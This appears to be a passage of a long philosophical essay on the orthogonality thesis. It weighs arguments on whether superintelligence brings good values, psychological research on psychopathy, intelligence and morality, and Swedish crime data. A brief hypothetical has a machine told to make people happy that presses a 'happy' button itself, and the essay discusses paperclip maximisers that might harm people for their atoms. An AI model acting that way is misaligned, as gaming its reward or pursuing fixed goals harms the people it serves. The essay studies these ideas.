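Petersen answers that the machine can aim for coherence, making its beliefs and possible goals fit together while treating all of them as open to revision. For example, if one version of its goal both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres long, something has to change. If the machine learns that a material doesn't exist, it should drop the goal of making paperclips from that material. He thinks this standard is definite enough to guide the machine but too formal to be a goal itself. People seem to do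 something similar. When Dickens's miser Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, we could say he always wanted happiness and has found a better way to get it, but "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of is hard to tell apart from choosing a new final goal.

Petersen doesn't think coherence is enough to make an agent good. He cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. So Petersen adds further steps to his argument.

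An agent whose plans are coherent over time has to treat its future selves as partners. For software that can copy and redesign itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Bostrom suggests that it might make more sense to group such agents into "teleological threads", lines of agents that share the same goals. Petersen argues that a machine would see that its thread also extends back to its human designers, who built it to serve their own aims. To work out its own goal, it should therefore learn what they wanted, which was presumably useful paperclips. If the designer was a mad scientist taking revenge on the boss of an office supply store, the machine would see that her goals also grew out of other people's. It would end up trying to make everyone's goals fit together, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

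The step from successors back to predecessors seems the weakest. A machine has a reason to care what its successors want, because their goals will affect whether paperclips get made. It has no similar reason to carry out its predecessors' wishes. A carpenter whose parents wanted her to be a violinist might hope that her apprentices will carry on her work, but that gives her no reason to take up the violin. Petersen can reply that the carpenter's goal is already settled while the machine's isn't, so the machine should treat its makers' wishes as evidence about what its goal is. That is reasonable if the machine takes its goal to be whatever its makers had in mind, but coherence alone doesn't require this, so somebody would have to build the machine to do it.

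The final step has a problem too, because there are many ways to make conflicting goals coherent. One is to find a fair compromise, and another is to ignore nearly all of them. A tyrant who gives no weight to his subjects' wishes can have a coherent plan for the country.

Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, since each step of the argument is plausible but all of them have to hold. (Six independent steps, each with an 82% chance of being true, would have about a 30% chance of all being true.) In a later paper, *Machines learning values* (2020), he still lists how a system could learn its final values among the unsolved philosophical problems.

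### Which machines would have to interpret their goals?

Petersen's argument doesn't apply if a machine's goal is already precise. He admits that a programmer might specify an exact alloy, shape and size for a paperclip, and that making as many of these as possible might be enough of a goal for a superintelligence. In that case, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble."

Totschnig thinks Petersen concedes too much, because no description stays exact forever. The definition of a metre, for example, relies on the speed of light in a vacuum, and therefore on a scientific theory that might turn out to be confused. Chemists once believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. A goal that mentioned phlogiston would make little sense today, and someone ordered to pursue it would have to decide what it now meant. A superintelligence might have to do the same with a goal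 that seems perfectly clear to us.

This is a good reason to doubt that we could predict exactly what a superintelligence would do with its instructions, but a poor reason to expect it to be kind. Chemists who gave up the phlogiston theory still wanted to explain burning, and a machine with a better theory of matter could still want whatever in that theory is closest to paperclips. A reply to the LessWrong essay *A semiotic critique of the orthogonality thesis* notes that a smarter agent can have a richer conception of its goal than a simpler agent without having a different goal.

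In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) points out that machines don't have to be pure maximisers. Planning programs often have goals that they either achieve or don't, such as making enough paperclips. Other systems choose an action that is good enough, because finding the best one would take too long. Dennis also rejects the claim that a rational agent would never do anything that changed its goal, since no machine has a perfect model of the world and one might change its own utility function by accident. But a machine that changes its goal by accident hasn't learned that the old goal was worthless, and the new one could easily be worse.

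Dennis also describes a machine with a hierarchy of goals, in which serving humanity ranks above making paperclips. It would stop making paperclips once people had enough, and might then turn to something more useful. The machine would be following its highest goal throughout, though an observer might think it had questioned its goal and found a better one. It would be safe only if its designers had chosen that highest goal well.

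Dennis finds it hard to imagine anything both superintelligent and as rigid as a paperclip maximiser, but she isn't convinced that this makes it impossible. The objection from reflection is weakest against such a machine, which has a fixed utility function over things it can measure, because the critic has to show that the design could never be very intelligent. The objection is stronger against a machine instructed in ordinary words, which it has to interpret before it can act. Even then, the result depends on what the machine counts as evidence. Suppose we tell three machines to make people happy. One asks what we meant, another looks up "happy" in a dictionary, and the third watches how often people press a button marked "happy". All three could make their goals coherent, and the third might conclude that it should press the button itself.

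## What does the sociopath example show?

Thought experiments about machines can't easily settle whether an intelligent mind could understand morality and ignore it, but some real people seem to do so. According to a common argument for the orthogonality thesis, effective sociopaths, who are clever but don't care about other people, show that intelligence doesn't by itself make someone moral, so we shouldn't count on it to make a machine moral.

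The sociopath argument addresses the thesis more directly than the Gandhi example, because it is about which goals an intelligent agent can have. It also depends on facts about people that psychologists have measured, and their results support part of it. But the people they describe are usually less effective than the sociopath in the story.

### The forum exchange

In a LessWrong thread, someone asked for the best resource for convincing a "typical smart tech-savvy person" that AI is an urgent danger. One commenter thought such a person would have to unlearn many assumptions about intelligence before accepting that a smart AI won't automatically be good. Another replied that the orthogonality thesis is already obvious, since "we know about highly intelligent sociopaths" and the evil geniuses of fiction.

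The first commenter thought this reply showed how unintuitive the thesis is. The commenter argued that sociopaths and evil geniuses are "broken, flawed humans, but still recognizably human", whereas an AI might have no emotions, and that an out-of-control superintelligence would be closer to a hurricane or a tsunami. The second commenter answered that hurricanes don't think and humans do, so an AI would be much closer to a human, especially if people built it by reverse-engineering the brain.

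The hurricane is a poor comparison in one respect, because a superintelligence might change course when people build a sea wall, and a hurricane doesn't. But the first commenter is right that the sociopath is a person with human wants. This makes the example limited evidence for a thesis about more or less any final goal, even if the sociopath is as clever as the argument assumes.

### What psychopathy is

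"Sociopath" is an everyday word. Researchers mostly study psychopathy, a personality pattern that includes callousness, lack of remorse and empathy, grandiosity, impulsivity, deceit and manipulation. They usually measure it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the psychologist Robert Hare designed for use with prisoners. An assessor interviews the person, reads their institutional files, and scores each of 20 traits 0, 1 or 2. Researchers commonly count someone as a psychopath if they score at least 30 out of 40. *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men* (Rodriguez, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that less than 1% of the general population meet that standard, compared with 15 to 25% of prisoners.

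Most of the traits fall into four groups, which researchers call facets. The interpersonal facet includes glib charm and lying, and the affective facet covers callousness and shallow emotions. The lifestyle facet includes impulsivity and irresponsibility, and the antisocial facet includes early behaviour problems and a varied criminal record. Outside prisons and clinics, researchers often use questionnaires in which people describe themselves.

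Antisocial personality disorder is a psychiatric diagnosis that overlaps with psychopathy but isn't the same. It rests mainly on behaviour, such as repeatedly violating other people's rights, and requires evidence of serious conduct problems before the age of 15. Its criteria don't include superficial charm or lack of empathy. Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, report that only a small share of people who meet the criteria for antisocial personality disorder are psychopaths. They also point out that psychopathy is a matter of degree. The cut-off of 30 is a convenience and doesn't separate two different kinds of people.

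The effective sociopath in the argument would probably not qualify as a psychopath on this checklist. The interpersonal and affective traits are worth at most 16 points, and two traits that belong to no facet are worth up to 4 more. A man who was as callous and manipulative as the checklist allows, but who was never impulsive, planned his life carefully and had no history of antisocial behaviour, could therefore score no more than 20. Studies that compare diagnosed psychopaths with other people would not include him among the psychopaths.

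### Are psychopaths unusually intelligent?

The idea of the brilliant psychopath comes from the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who wrote the first formal criteria for psychopathy in 1941 and thought the psychopath was "usually more clever than the average person". *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* quotes this remark and adds that Hare, in later work with Craig Neumann, found little reason to believe it. Fictional characters such as Hannibal Lecter, the cannibal psychiatrist in *The Silence of the Lambs*, have kept the idea alive.

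Several teams have since tested it with meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) covers psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency towards cynical manipulation). It compares two hypotheses. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that intelligent people are more likely to exploit others, perhaps because they can avoid the consequences. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people turn to manipulation because they can't succeed in more acceptable ways.

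Data from 48 samples with 10,313 people supported neither hypothesis. The average correlations with intelligence ranged from −.05 to .03, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The team had excluded prisoners and psychiatric patients, which Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues criticise because so much research on psychopathy takes place in prisons. The exclusion is useful for the sociopath argument, though, since an effective sociopath is more likely to have an office job than to be in prison.

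Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues included prisoners and patients in their analysis of 94 studies, which covered 46,784 people and several antisocial disorders. They found that intelligence had a correlation of −.07 with psychopathy and −.13 with antisocial personality disorder. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a later meta-analysis with stricter criteria for including studies, found nearly the same correlation for psychopathy, −.075, from 34,253 people. It found no significant relationship between intelligence and Machiavellianism or narcissism, though far fewer people took part in those studies.

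A correlation of −.07 is tiny. It means that differences in psychopathy account for about half of 1% of the differences in intelligence. If we measure psychopathy in standard deviations from the average, as $z$, and intelligence on the usual IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the expected IQ is

$$\text{IQ}=100+15\,r\,z$$

where $r$ is the correlation. For someone two standard deviations above average in psychopathy, which is higher than about 98% of people, a correlation of −.07 gives an expected IQ of 98.

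One result suggests a stronger relationship. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* pooled the original scores from seven studies, covering 966 people, and found a correlation of −.32, although most of the studies had shown about −.1 on their own. Each study may have covered too narrow a range of people to reveal the full relationship. But pooling can also create a correlation, for instance if one institution's residents are both more psychopathic and less educated than another's. The paper puts more trust in the larger analysis.

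Even with the stronger figure, some psychopaths would still be clever. The table shows what to expect among people two standard deviations above average in psychopathy if both traits are normally distributed.

| Correlation between psychopathy and intelligence | Average IQ | Share with an IQ above 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.3% |
| −.07 | 98 | 1.6% |
| −.32 | 90 | 0.3% |

Based on the last row, a country with a million such people would still have nearly 3,000 with an IQ above 130. The calculation is rough, but the pooled data showed no sign of a curved relationship that would make it badly wrong.

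The facets tell a more complicated story than the total score. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues report the following correlations with overall IQ.

| Facet | Examples | Correlation with IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Charm, lying, manipulation | .14 |
| Affective | Callousness, shallow emotions | −.16 |
| Lifestyle | Impulsivity, irresponsibility | −.05 |
| Antisocial | Early behaviour problems, varied crimes | −.12 |

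Only the first two are statistically significant, and the first only barely. The same analysis found almost no relationship between the interpersonal facet and either verbal or non-verbal intelligence taken separately, and *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* found none, so the evidence doesn't establish that manipulators are clever. The affective result matters more because that facet comes closest to what people mean by lacking moral concern. It is associated with slightly lower intelligence, by about 2.4 IQ points for each standard deviation.

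Psychopathy correlates only weakly with intelligence, so psychopaths are about as intelligent as other people on average. The sociopath argument requires only that intelligence and a lack of concern for others can occur together, and correlations this weak allow many people to have both. The correlations don't show whether intelligent psychopaths understand the morality they ignore.

### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

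The sociopath in the argument knows that fraud is wrong and commits it anyway. Philosophers call someone who understands moral claims but isn't moved by them an amoralist. Real psychopaths are a weaker example if they don't understand that fraud is wrong, because someone who expects intelligent minds to converge on good values could say that a mind with full understanding would care. Psychologists can't easily test for full understanding, but they have studied whether psychopaths answer moral questions the same way other people do.

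In one test, people sort bad behaviour into moral and conventional kinds. Hitting a classmate would normally be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, whereas talking in class is wrong only because there is a rule against it. The psychologist James Blair reported that psychopaths have trouble with this distinction and blamed their lack of empathy. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues later told their subjects that half the items belonged in each category, and found that people with higher psychopathy scores did no worse overall.

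*Psychopaths and blame*, a philosophical paper on the dispute, argues that this version was too easy because subjects knew how many items belonged in each category, which helped them work out answers they might not have reached by themselves. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in people's answers. The paper finds this unsurprising, since a clever person can pick up the pattern in how others use moral words. People who scored high on the affective facet still did worse, which the paper explains by suggesting that the clever strategies sometimes failed and these people then had to rely on their own moral judgements.

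This criticism fits the sociopath argument quite well. A machine that had learned everything people say about right and wrong could pass the test in the same way, and passing wouldn't show that it cared. But according to the same criticism, something is missing from the psychopath's understanding, and intelligence only partly makes up for it.

Another kind of test uses moral dilemmas. A runaway train is about to kill five people, and you can save them by switching it to a track where it will kill one. Most people find this more acceptable than pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the train, though either act kills one person and saves five. If emotion explains this difference, people with little empathy should be more willing to push the man.

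In 2010, Maaike Cima and colleagues gave dilemmas like these to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people, and all three groups answered in a similar pattern. Cima's team concluded that psychopaths understand moral principles but don't care about them. The sociopath argument depends on this conclusion, but the study was small. Later researchers took a correlation of .02 from it, based on 32 men, and a study of that size would more often than not fail to detect a real correlation of .3.

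Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 people. Some studies used dilemmas. In others, people explained their moral decisions, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and scored higher for appealing to general principles than to self-interest. Psychopathy correlated at .14 with unusual answers, which accounts for about 2% of the differences between people. The correlation was .18 in published studies but only .03 in unpublished ones, so the true relationship may be even weaker.

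Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person for five as a sign of abnormal judgement, but an unusual answer isn't always a mistake, and many utilitarian philosophers would give the same one and defend it. The measure can't distinguish someone who has thought hard about saving lives from someone who doesn't mind pushing a stranger off a bridge.

Studies that separate these possibilities suggest that psychopaths do differ, though not always in what they say is right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that people with these traits differ in what they say they would do, but not in what they judge to be acceptable. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites similar results, along with evidence that psychopathic people find moral conflicts less unpleasant. We would expect roughly this pattern from people who know the rules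 and feel little pressure to follow them.

Other results also point to differences in judgement. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a preregistered study of 443 people, used a statistical model to separate how much people's answers depended on consequences, on moral norms and on a general reluctance to act. People with more psychopathic traits differed chiefly in giving less weight to the norms. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything. In that study, psychopathy did affect answers to separate questions about causing emotional distress. Marshall and colleagues also analysed a smaller set of studies on which considerations people find morally relevant. More psychopathic people attached less importance to harm, with a correlation of −.26.

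That last result is hard to interpret, because people who say that harm matters less to them could be showing poor understanding or just being honest. On the whole, psychopaths seem to know what other people consider wrong nearly as well as anyone else does. Their judgements differ modestly, most clearly when the question is about other people's feelings. The evidence therefore supports the idea that a sociopath can predict moral judgements while caring little about what is being judged, but it gives less support to the idea that a sociopath can have perfect moral understanding.

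### Do they plan well?

Intelligence in Bostrom's sense includes planning, which someone with a high IQ can still do badly. The philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Heidi Maibom have argued that psychopaths plan badly for themselves as well as treating others badly. If so, they aren't clear examples of intelligence without morality, because they are deficient in both. Their indifference to other people might come from the same fault as their indifference to their own future.

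There is evidence that psychopaths plan badly, but it comes mostly from the impulsive side of psychopathy. Rodriguez and colleagues gave 811 imprisoned men several tests of executive function, the skills used to plan, switch between tasks and hold back hasty responses. Men with more interpersonal traits did better at listing words that begin with a given letter, explaining proverbs and suppressing an automatic answer, while men with more antisocial traits did worse at the last two. On the Tower Test, which requires planning a series of moves to build a tower, none of the four facets of psychopathy predicted the score on its own. All the relationships were weak. Even on the word-listing test, where they were strongest, the four facets and age together explained only about 7% of the differences between the men.

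*Psychopathy and Decision-Making* reports a similar division among offenders who played a gambling game with dice. Those with more antisocial traits made riskier choices, with a correlation of −.35 between those traits and the score for safe play. Callousness and egocentricity had no significant relationship with the score, nor did general intelligence. In *Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders*, a study of 214 men, those with a more impulsive and irresponsible lifestyle spent less time thinking before they started a planning task. This study is also weak evidence against the effective sociopath, because men with more of the affective traits of psychopathy used less efficient strategies in a test of spatial memory.

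Psychopathy is also partly defined by bad planning. The checklist gives points for impulsivity, irresponsibility and a lack of long-term goals, so people with high total scores will tend to plan badly whatever the relationship between planning and conscience. Their bad planning would count against the sociopath argument only if callousness itself went with bad planning, and the dice game and the Tower Test give little sign that it does.

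### Do they succeed?

*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* finds no convincing evidence that psychopaths get ahead at work, although several researchers have described them as smooth operators who reach powerful positions in business or politics. If ruthlessness and skill often went together, we might expect to see such success. The paper also warns against inferring ability from behaviour, since someone who constantly tries to manipulate people isn't necessarily good at it, just as someone who constantly plays the violin may not play it well.

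*A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined results from 245 samples with 43,907 people. Those with more psychopathic or Machiavellian traits consistently did their jobs less well and were more likely to do things that harmed their employers, such as stealing or mistreating colleagues.

However, an employer's idea of good performance differs from the sociopath's. A manager who takes credit for other people's work might be bad for the company and still get the promotion he wanted. To find out whether psychopaths are effective in Bostrom's sense, we would have to know what they were aiming at and how often they got it, which job ratings don't measure.

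Some studies that look at success more broadly give a more favorable picture of psychopaths. Silverio, Lyons and Burton (2023), in *Dangerously Intelligent*, distinguish primary psychopathy, which is callous and unemotional, from secondary psychopathy, which is impulsive and reckless. They link the primary kind to success in education, careers and life generally, and the secondary kind to crime. O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) mention that boldness, which some researchers count as part of psychopathy, is associated with better performance among American presidents.

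Whether boldness is part of psychopathy is controversial. In the analysis by Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues, boldness correlated with IQ at .15, so counting it makes psychopaths look more capable. But a firefighter who runs into a burning building is bold too, so the successes of bold people are weak evidence about whether someone can be intelligent and not care about others.

### Railton's entanglement hypothesis

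Psychopaths also appear in an argument against the spirit of the orthogonality thesis. Dung reports that Railton cites their cognitive deficits as evidence of entanglement, the view that learning to reason well and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. Railton hypothesizes that responsiveness to ethical features might be a deep feature of any artificial system with high general intelligence, "not easily removed without serious impairment of other aspects of general intelligence".

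A child's early learning shows how this could work. A girl who wants to keep a friend has to notice what frightens him, what he finds unfair and which promises he is relying on. Learning these facts makes her better at predicting what he will do, and she also has to consider them to act morally. If she learned to ignore them, she might become both less kind and worse at predicting him.

Railton's claim is about what tends to happen, not about every possible superintelligence, so it doesn't contradict Bostrom's claim about which agents are possible. But if Railton is right, a system that became superintelligent by learning roughly as people do would probably acquire moral abilities too. Dung replies that a machine could have these abilities without being motivated by them.

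Psychopaths offer a way to test the hypothesis, at least in people. If moral and non-moral learning depend heavily on each other, people with the least moral concern should also have serious difficulties with non-moral learning. The best evidence that they do is the correlation of −.16 between affective traits and IQ, which is in the direction Railton would expect. But a difference of two or three IQ points is hardly a serious impairment, and a poor education or a troubled childhood could produce some of it. In the study by Rodriguez and colleagues, affective traits had no reliable relationship with any of the tests once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

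Railton could answer that IQ tests measure how well people solve puzzles with clear answers, while the abilities that depend on moral learning may be social ones, such as keeping other people's trust for twenty years. The poor job performance of psychopathic employees fits this suggestion, as does their trouble with questions about emotional distress. He could also say that psychopaths have some moral learning, since they grow up among people who teach them rules, and most of them may retain some concern for others. They would then show only what happens when part of moral learning is missing.

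These are reasonable answers, but they make the hypothesis harder to test and psychopaths weaker evidence for it. The rarity of psychopaths doesn't help much either. Fewer than one person in a hundred meets the cut-off, which we would expect if intelligence normally brought moral concern with it. But we would also expect this if our ancestors had evolved sympathy for a separate reason, because they depended on each other to survive. A machine without that history might be intelligent but lack sympathy.

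### What one case can refute

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept nearly all of this evidence. The claim that intelligence necessarily brings moral concern covers every intelligent mind, so a single exception refutes it. One highly capable psychopath who doesn't care about anyone would be enough, even if most psychopaths are impulsive, unremarkable and bad at their jobs.

Highly intelligent sociopaths very likely exist. Cleckley's case reports describe highly intelligent people who behaved psychopathically, and the correlations between psychopathy and intelligence are much too weak to rule out the combination. Callousness also seems separable from the impulsive traits that cause most of the problems with planning. The clearest cases may be missing from the research because these people have never had a reason to see a psychologist, and would score below the cut-off for psychopathy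 if they did.

If researchers rarely meet effective sociopaths, most of what people believe about them comes from biographies, films and former colleagues, and should be treated with caution. A ruthless executive may love her children and be loyal to her friends, in which case her moral concern is narrow rather than absent. The checklist can't establish that some capable people have no moral concern at all, but it is fairly safe to say that some have very little.

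One case can't refute a general tendency. A man who smoked until he was 95 shows that smoking doesn't always kill people early, but a doctor shouldn't base advice on him. Similarly, an effective sociopath refutes the view that intelligence guarantees moral concern but doesn't refute Railton's hypothesis. To judge how a particular AI is likely to turn out, we need to know about tendencies, and whether human tendencies carry over to machines.

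### From sociopaths to paperclips

The example supports only a small part of the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis covers more or less any final goal, while sociopaths want familiar things such as money, status, sex, excitement and power over other people. Several items on the checklist describe such wants, including a need for stimulation and a habit of living at others' expense. Most people want some of these things too, and sociopaths differ mainly in lacking the concern for others that would hold them back.

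The effective sociopath is evidence only against the claim that highly intelligent minds converge on moral goals. Someone who believed that they all become selfish could regard the sociopath as an early sign of it. The example also doesn't show that the range of possible goals extends to maximising the number of paperclips, since no psychologist has described a patient with that as their only final goal. To show this, defenders still need the arguments about planners and payment.

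The first commenter in the forum exchange was right in this respect. Someone who accepts the thesis because of sociopaths may expect an AI to be greedy or cruel, and be reassured by one that shows no sign of either. A paperclip maximiser would have no wish to dominate anyone and would never be bored. It could be polite, patient and truthful for years if that led to more paperclips.

The second commenter also has a point. The more closely an AI resembles a human mind, the more relevant the evidence about psychopaths becomes. But an AI that resembled people would also be less likely to have a goal like paperclips, so the sociopath example is most informative about the machines that illustrate the thesis least well. This may not comfort someone worried about such a machine, since a superintelligence that wanted power and cared about nobody would still be very bad.

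The example also covers only human levels of intelligence. People who expect sufficiently intelligent minds to become moral can therefore argue that no sociopath has been intelligent enough. The data don't rule this out, because two abilities that are separable at one level might depend on each other at a higher one. For example, a child can learn to add without understanding why the method works, but a mathematician can't get far without that kind of understanding.

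The data don't support this hope either. If the correlation of −.07 held for a mind ten standard deviations above the human average in intelligence, we would expect that mind to be 0.7 standard deviations below average in psychopathy. About a quarter of people alive today are less psychopathic than that. The extrapolation is reckless, though, because it treats a superintelligence as a very clever person, the mistake that Bostrom's comparison of Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill was meant to prevent.

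## Do more intelligent people have better values?

One effective sociopath is enough to refute the claim that intelligence guarantees moral concern, but a single case can't show whether more intelligent people generally have better values. That question concerns the last of the four claims called the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated in existing minds. Among humans they seem to be correlated, though weakly. More intelligent people commit fewer violent crimes and, in some studies, give more to charity. It is less clear that this comes from having better values, because intelligence also helps people stay out of trouble.

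### Armstrong's scientists

Armstrong begins his defence of the thesis with scientists and mathematicians, the stereotype of highly intelligent people. Their politics ranged from the left-wing Oppenheimer to the right-wing von Neumann. Darwin was very humanitarian, and so was Einstein outside his private life. Armstrong calls Wernher von Braun, who built rockets for Nazi Germany and later the United States, amoral. He says few scientists have been in a position to do real evil, but he names four who did. The mathematician Oswald Teichmüller and the physicist Philipp Lenard were ardent Nazis. Ted Kaczynski, another mathematician, killed three people with homemade bombs, and Shirō Ishii ran a Japanese army unit that performed lethal experiments on prisoners.

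Armstrong says only that the examples in this list "hint" that intelligence and ethics vary independently "to some extent". He also acknowledges that many scientists simply held the conventional views of their time.

Armstrong's list shows that a brilliant person can be humane or murderous, but not how common either is, because he chose the names for their variety and doesn't compare them with less intelligent people. One could also list millionaires who left school at 15 and poor people with doctorates, even though people with more education earn more on average.

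Later in the paper, Armstrong surveys a wide range of human motives, including those of saints, serial killers, foot fetishists, firefighters, conceptual artists, people who ate parts of their own bodies, and crowds who enjoyed watching torture and executions. He concludes that if people can program a human-level AI at all, they could give it any goal that any human has ever had. Hand-picked examples are enough for this argument, since one person with a goal proves that a human-level mind can have it. But Armstrong doesn't say how intelligent these people were, so the survey doesn't show whether more intelligent people have better values. It also slightly overstates how much human motives vary, because a person with a very odd desire usually wants friends, food and sleep as well, whereas a paperclip maximiser wants only paperclips.

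### Aaronson's practical version

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2023), in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, draws the opposite lesson from history. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with IQs of 180 have mastered philosophy and science and now care mostly about heroin. But he calls this "a nontrivial achievement", because it has normally taken some effort to make intelligence and goals so unrelated. He therefore rejects what he calls the practical version of the orthogonality thesis. "At most," he writes, "I believe in the Pretty Large Angle Thesis." Orthogonal lines meet at 90 degrees, and he thinks the angle between intelligence and good goals is somewhat smaller.

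The practical version, which Aaronson doesn't define exactly, seems to be the claim that greater intelligence gives us no reason to expect better goals. He argues that anyone who believes this can't regard education and knowledge as means of moral improvement, and would have to want only people who share their values to be educated. He concedes that the world would be better if A. Q. Khan, who helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons, had never learned how. But he thinks that education has, on the whole, improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and that it led to the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women.

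Aaronson also describes the Second World War as a huge test of the thesis. Some Nazis were professors, but he says most of them were mediocrities who resented their better colleagues. The physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan were among the few exceptions. The Allies had Turing, Fermi, von Neumann and many other great scientists, and philosophers such as Bertrand Russell and Karl Popper. He thinks the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted smarter and more thoughtful people.

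Armstrong's list is a problem for this account, because Lenard had won a Nobel Prize and mathematicians still study Teichmüller's ideas. A larger problem is that many of the scientists who helped the Allies had fled persecution. Fermi, for example, left Italy after it passed anti-Jewish laws that threatened his wife. Aaronson is right that the Axis countries lost a great deal of talent through their cruelty. But people who have to escape to protect their families will leave whether or not clever people tend to prefer the more moral side, so their departure is weak evidence of that tendency. The winning side also included Stalin's Soviet Union, and we can't learn much about a correlation between intelligence and values from a single war with many causes.

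His argument about education is harder to dismiss. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a LessWrong essay, quotes it with approval, but a commenter there offers a good reply. Knowledge helps people achieve their goals, and most people already have some moral goals, such as sparing those around them pain. A child who learns that stealing makes the victim suffer may stop stealing, but a psychopath who learns the same thing won't. Similarly, a stupid paperclip maximiser could "improve" by listening to a clever one, which might teach it to burn people for their atoms. On this view, education can improve people morally because they usually have some moral concern already, but we needn't expect it to improve a mind that has none.

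The essay argues that becoming smarter changes people's values too. It claims that more rational people are more likely to become utilitarians and less likely to condemn things merely because they find them disgusting. But someone who stops condemning a harmless practice may have always cared about preventing harm, and only now realised that the practice causes none. As with Gandhi's change of mind about caste, we can describe this either as a new value or as a better understanding of an old one.

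Another commenter had never heard the idea that university makes students more ethical, and thought it worth testing. A narrower idea, that moral teaching improves the conduct of young offenders, has been easier to test. *Effectiveness of Moral Developmental Interventions for Youth Engaged in Delinquent Behavior* combined 11 studies of programmes meant to advance offenders' moral development. The average effect on reoffending was 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.14 to 0.20, so the programmes had no detectable effect. This is only weak evidence against Aaronson's view, which concerns centuries of learning across whole societies rather than courses for teenagers already in trouble.

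Other readers of the essay complain that Aaronson is attacking something stronger than the orthogonality thesis, which says only that intelligence and good goals don't have to go together. Bostrom's statement of the thesis does say only that, but Aaronson says he accepts this possibility and rejects the practical claim. He has since sounded less sure. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a blog post about the book of that name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he says he doesn't know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice". In the comments he gives a human version of the thesis, that having a PhD doesn't make you any less likely to become a Nazi. He is sceptical of strong claims like this, but doesn't think the answer is obvious.

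### Intelligence and crime

Criminal records are a crude measure of people's values, but they exist for whole populations. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by...*, used Swedish registers to compare the intelligence test scores of 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975 with court records up to 2009. The men had taken the test at about 18, when they enlisted for compulsory military service. In the largest group the researchers analysed, pairs of full brothers, 6.6% of the men had a conviction for a violent crime such as assault, robbery or making threats. The convicted men had scored on average 0.72 standard deviations lower than the others, or about 11 IQ points.

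The researchers modelled a man's chance of having a conviction roughly as

$$P=\Phi\big(a+b\,(s-5)\big)$$

Here $s$ is his score on a nine-point scale with an average of 5, where each point equals 7.5 IQ points. The function $\Phi$, taken from the normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. The constant $a$ sets the chance for a man of average intelligence, and $b$ determines how quickly the chance changes as the score rises.

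They estimated $b$ at −.19. It shrank only slightly, to −.18, when they adjusted for family income in childhood, growing up with a single mother and the size of the home town. It shrank to −.10 when they compared full brothers. The table shows roughly what these estimates mean if an average man's chance is 5.7%, which fits the Swedish data.

| IQ | Chance of a violent conviction if $b$ = −.19 | Chance if $b$ = −.10 |
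|---|---|---|
| 85 | 11.5% | 8.4% |
| 100 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 115 | 2.5% | 3.8% |

Full brothers who grow up together have the same parents and home, so nothing they share completely can explain a difference between them. The fall from −.19 to −.10 therefore suggests that family background accounts for part of the relationship. It accounts for less than half, because test errors distort comparisons between brothers more than other comparisons. Some of the remaining relationship may also not be an effect of intelligence. Brothers can differ in traits such as impulsivity, and Frisell and colleagues point out that their method can't separate these traits from intelligence.

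Some earlier studies found that the relationship shrinks when researchers adjust for school performance. Frisell's team warns against giving this much weight, because if low ability leads to failure at school, and that failure leads to crime, then adjusting for schooling hides part of the effect researchers are trying to measure. Social class seems to explain little of the relationship. *Assessing Patterns of Anti-Social and Risky Behaviour in the Millennium Cohort Study* cites an analysis of 35 studies in which the average relationship between class and crime was only −.09.

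Clever criminals may also be better at avoiding conviction. Frisell's team thinks this probably explains part of their result, since less able offenders may be easier to identify and may do worse under interrogation. It is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the relationship also appears in self-reported offences. *The Role of Dynamic Risk and Protective Factors in Predicting Violent Recidivism* cites a review that found this relationship in both self-reports and official records, with delinquents generally scoring about half a standard deviation lower.

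A more recent meta-analysis covers aggression as well as crime. Dolan (2026), in *People who engage in impulsive violence tend to have lower IQ scores*, reports that Ángel Romero-Martínez and colleagues reviewed 131 studies. Among 33,118 people, the correlations between intelligence and violent or aggressive behaviour ranged from −.09 to −.20, and differences in social class did not seem to explain them. These figures allow us to take Aaronson's joke literally, because a correlation is the cosine of an angle between two variables:

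$$r=\cos\theta$$

If we treat non-violence as a rough stand-in for good values, correlations of .09 and .20 correspond to angles of about 85 and 78 degrees between intelligence and good values. Both are fairly close to 90 degrees, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.

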